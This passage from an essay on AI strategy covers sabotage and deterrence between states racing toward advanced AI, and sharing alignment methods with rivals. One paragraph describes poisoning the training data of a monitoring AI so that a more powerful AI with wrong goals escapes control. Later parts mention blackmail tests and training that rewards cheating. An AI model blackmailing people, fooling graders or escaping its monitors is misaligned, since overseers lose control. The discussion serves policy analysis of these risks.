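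Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what it is computing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. A breakthrough may also come from a better training method that needs no new buildings. A rival could therefore notice a breakthrough too late, or attack a data centre that was only serving customers.

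Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much. A developer can keep backup copies of its weights, and the American cyberattacks in *AI 2027* do little immediate damage. Better security would make sabotage harder, because SL5 is supposed to protect models from tampering and disruption as well as theft. A country that fully secured its project would have less to fear from its rivals' threats, so this kind of deterrence depends on projects keeping some weaknesses, which thieves could also exploit.

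Sabotage could also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes an attacker who tampers with the training data of an AI that monitors a more powerful one. If the powerful AI has the wrong goals, it might then escape control. According to the essay, such tampering could be much easier than stealing the weights, because a company can limit what leaves its network but has to let large amounts of training data in.

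The danger of escalation is greatest when a state has little time and poor information. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state would lose 100 units if a rival became dominant, and that sabotage would certainly stop the rival but has a 10% chance of starting a war in which the state would lose 80. Sabotage then has an expected loss of 8, so the state gains from it if it thinks there is more than an 8% chance that the rival is about to succeed. It would therefore sabotage the rival even if it were 90% sure that the rival was not about to succeed.

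The result depends heavily on how much a state would lose if a rival became dominant. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to end nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another, because it could not guarantee a successful first strike or provide a perfect defence. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state might lose only 20 from a rival's success, and the threshold for attacking would rise to 40%. But Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, and that fear of a rival's breakthrough could lead to a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were impossible. He adds that states may be unable to trace covert sabotage, which makes it hard to deter by threatening punishment.

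Threats of sabotage could slow the race or speed it up. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from trying to win, but it also has more reason to hide its project and rush through the stage when it is vulnerable, with less outside scrutiny and less alignment work. The Lowy Institute published an article arguing that deterrence fails in a winner-take-all contest because each state wants to launch even an unsafe system before its rival does. Threats of sabotage are therefore a poor substitute for an agreement. They would be more useful for enforcing one, because inspectors could then supply better information and both sides would know in advance what would provoke a response.

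### Giving rivals alignment methods

Mueller also discusses reassurance, including agreements to share technology, as a way to make an attack less attractive. Sharing alignment methods could also make a rival's hurried or stolen system less dangerous. This would help even when nobody can prevent the theft, because a thief can read published methods without admitting to it.

Anthropic has already published the training method that did best in its blackmail tests, and another developer could try it cheaply. But a rival that has not tested for a fault will not know to fix it, so sharing tests may be as valuable as sharing training methods.

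Many alignment methods also make models more useful, so helping a rival with alignment could speed up its AI development. The table gives rough judgments of how much each kind of help could do this.

| What a developer shares | How it could make a rival's system safer | How it could speed the rival up |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of accidents and near misses | The rival can avoid the same failure | Very little |
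| Tests for deception and other faults | The rival finds faults it had missed | Little, unless they reveal how the developer trains its models |
| Training examples of good behaviour | They can repair an unfinished or stolen model | Somewhat, because a reliable model sells better |
| Tools for monitoring agents | The rival can stop an agent before it does damage | Somewhat, because the rival can trust more agents with research |
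| Fixes for training that rewards cheating | The model learns to do the task instead of fooling the grader | Possibly a lot, because the same fixes make training more effective |

Sharing alignment methods can be worthwhile even if it speeds the rival up. In the earlier calculation of the risk from haste, a rival that spends 6 months on alignment, when the work takes 12 on average, has a 61% chance of leaving the problem unsolved. If shared methods cut the average to 6 months, the chance falls to 37%. If they also help the rival finish sooner, so that it spends only 4 months on alignment, the chance is 51%, still lower than without sharing. If it spends only 3 months, the chance returns to 61%. In this example, sharing reduces the danger from the rival's system as long as it cuts the necessary alignment work by a larger proportion than it cuts the time the rival spends on that work.

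The calculation leaves out the leader's reaction, and the leader may hurry if it sees the rival catching up. In Gan's model, labs also race harder when safety research improves, but the extra racing cancels only about a quarter of the benefit.

A developer could start by sharing accident reports and tests, which give away the least, and withhold methods that would noticeably speed up training. It could publish what it shares so that other researchers can check it, since a rival might suspect a hidden flaw in anything sent privately. A thief may start using a stolen model within days, so safety methods published months later would come too late.

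Sharing alignment methods with a rival is hardest to justify when the rival's intentions are the main danger. The methods help developers make an AI do what they want, so sharing them could turn an unreliable weapon into a reliable one. A government has good reason to help even a hostile rival with alignment if it mainly fears losing control of AI, but much less if it mainly fears what the rival would do with an obedient AI.
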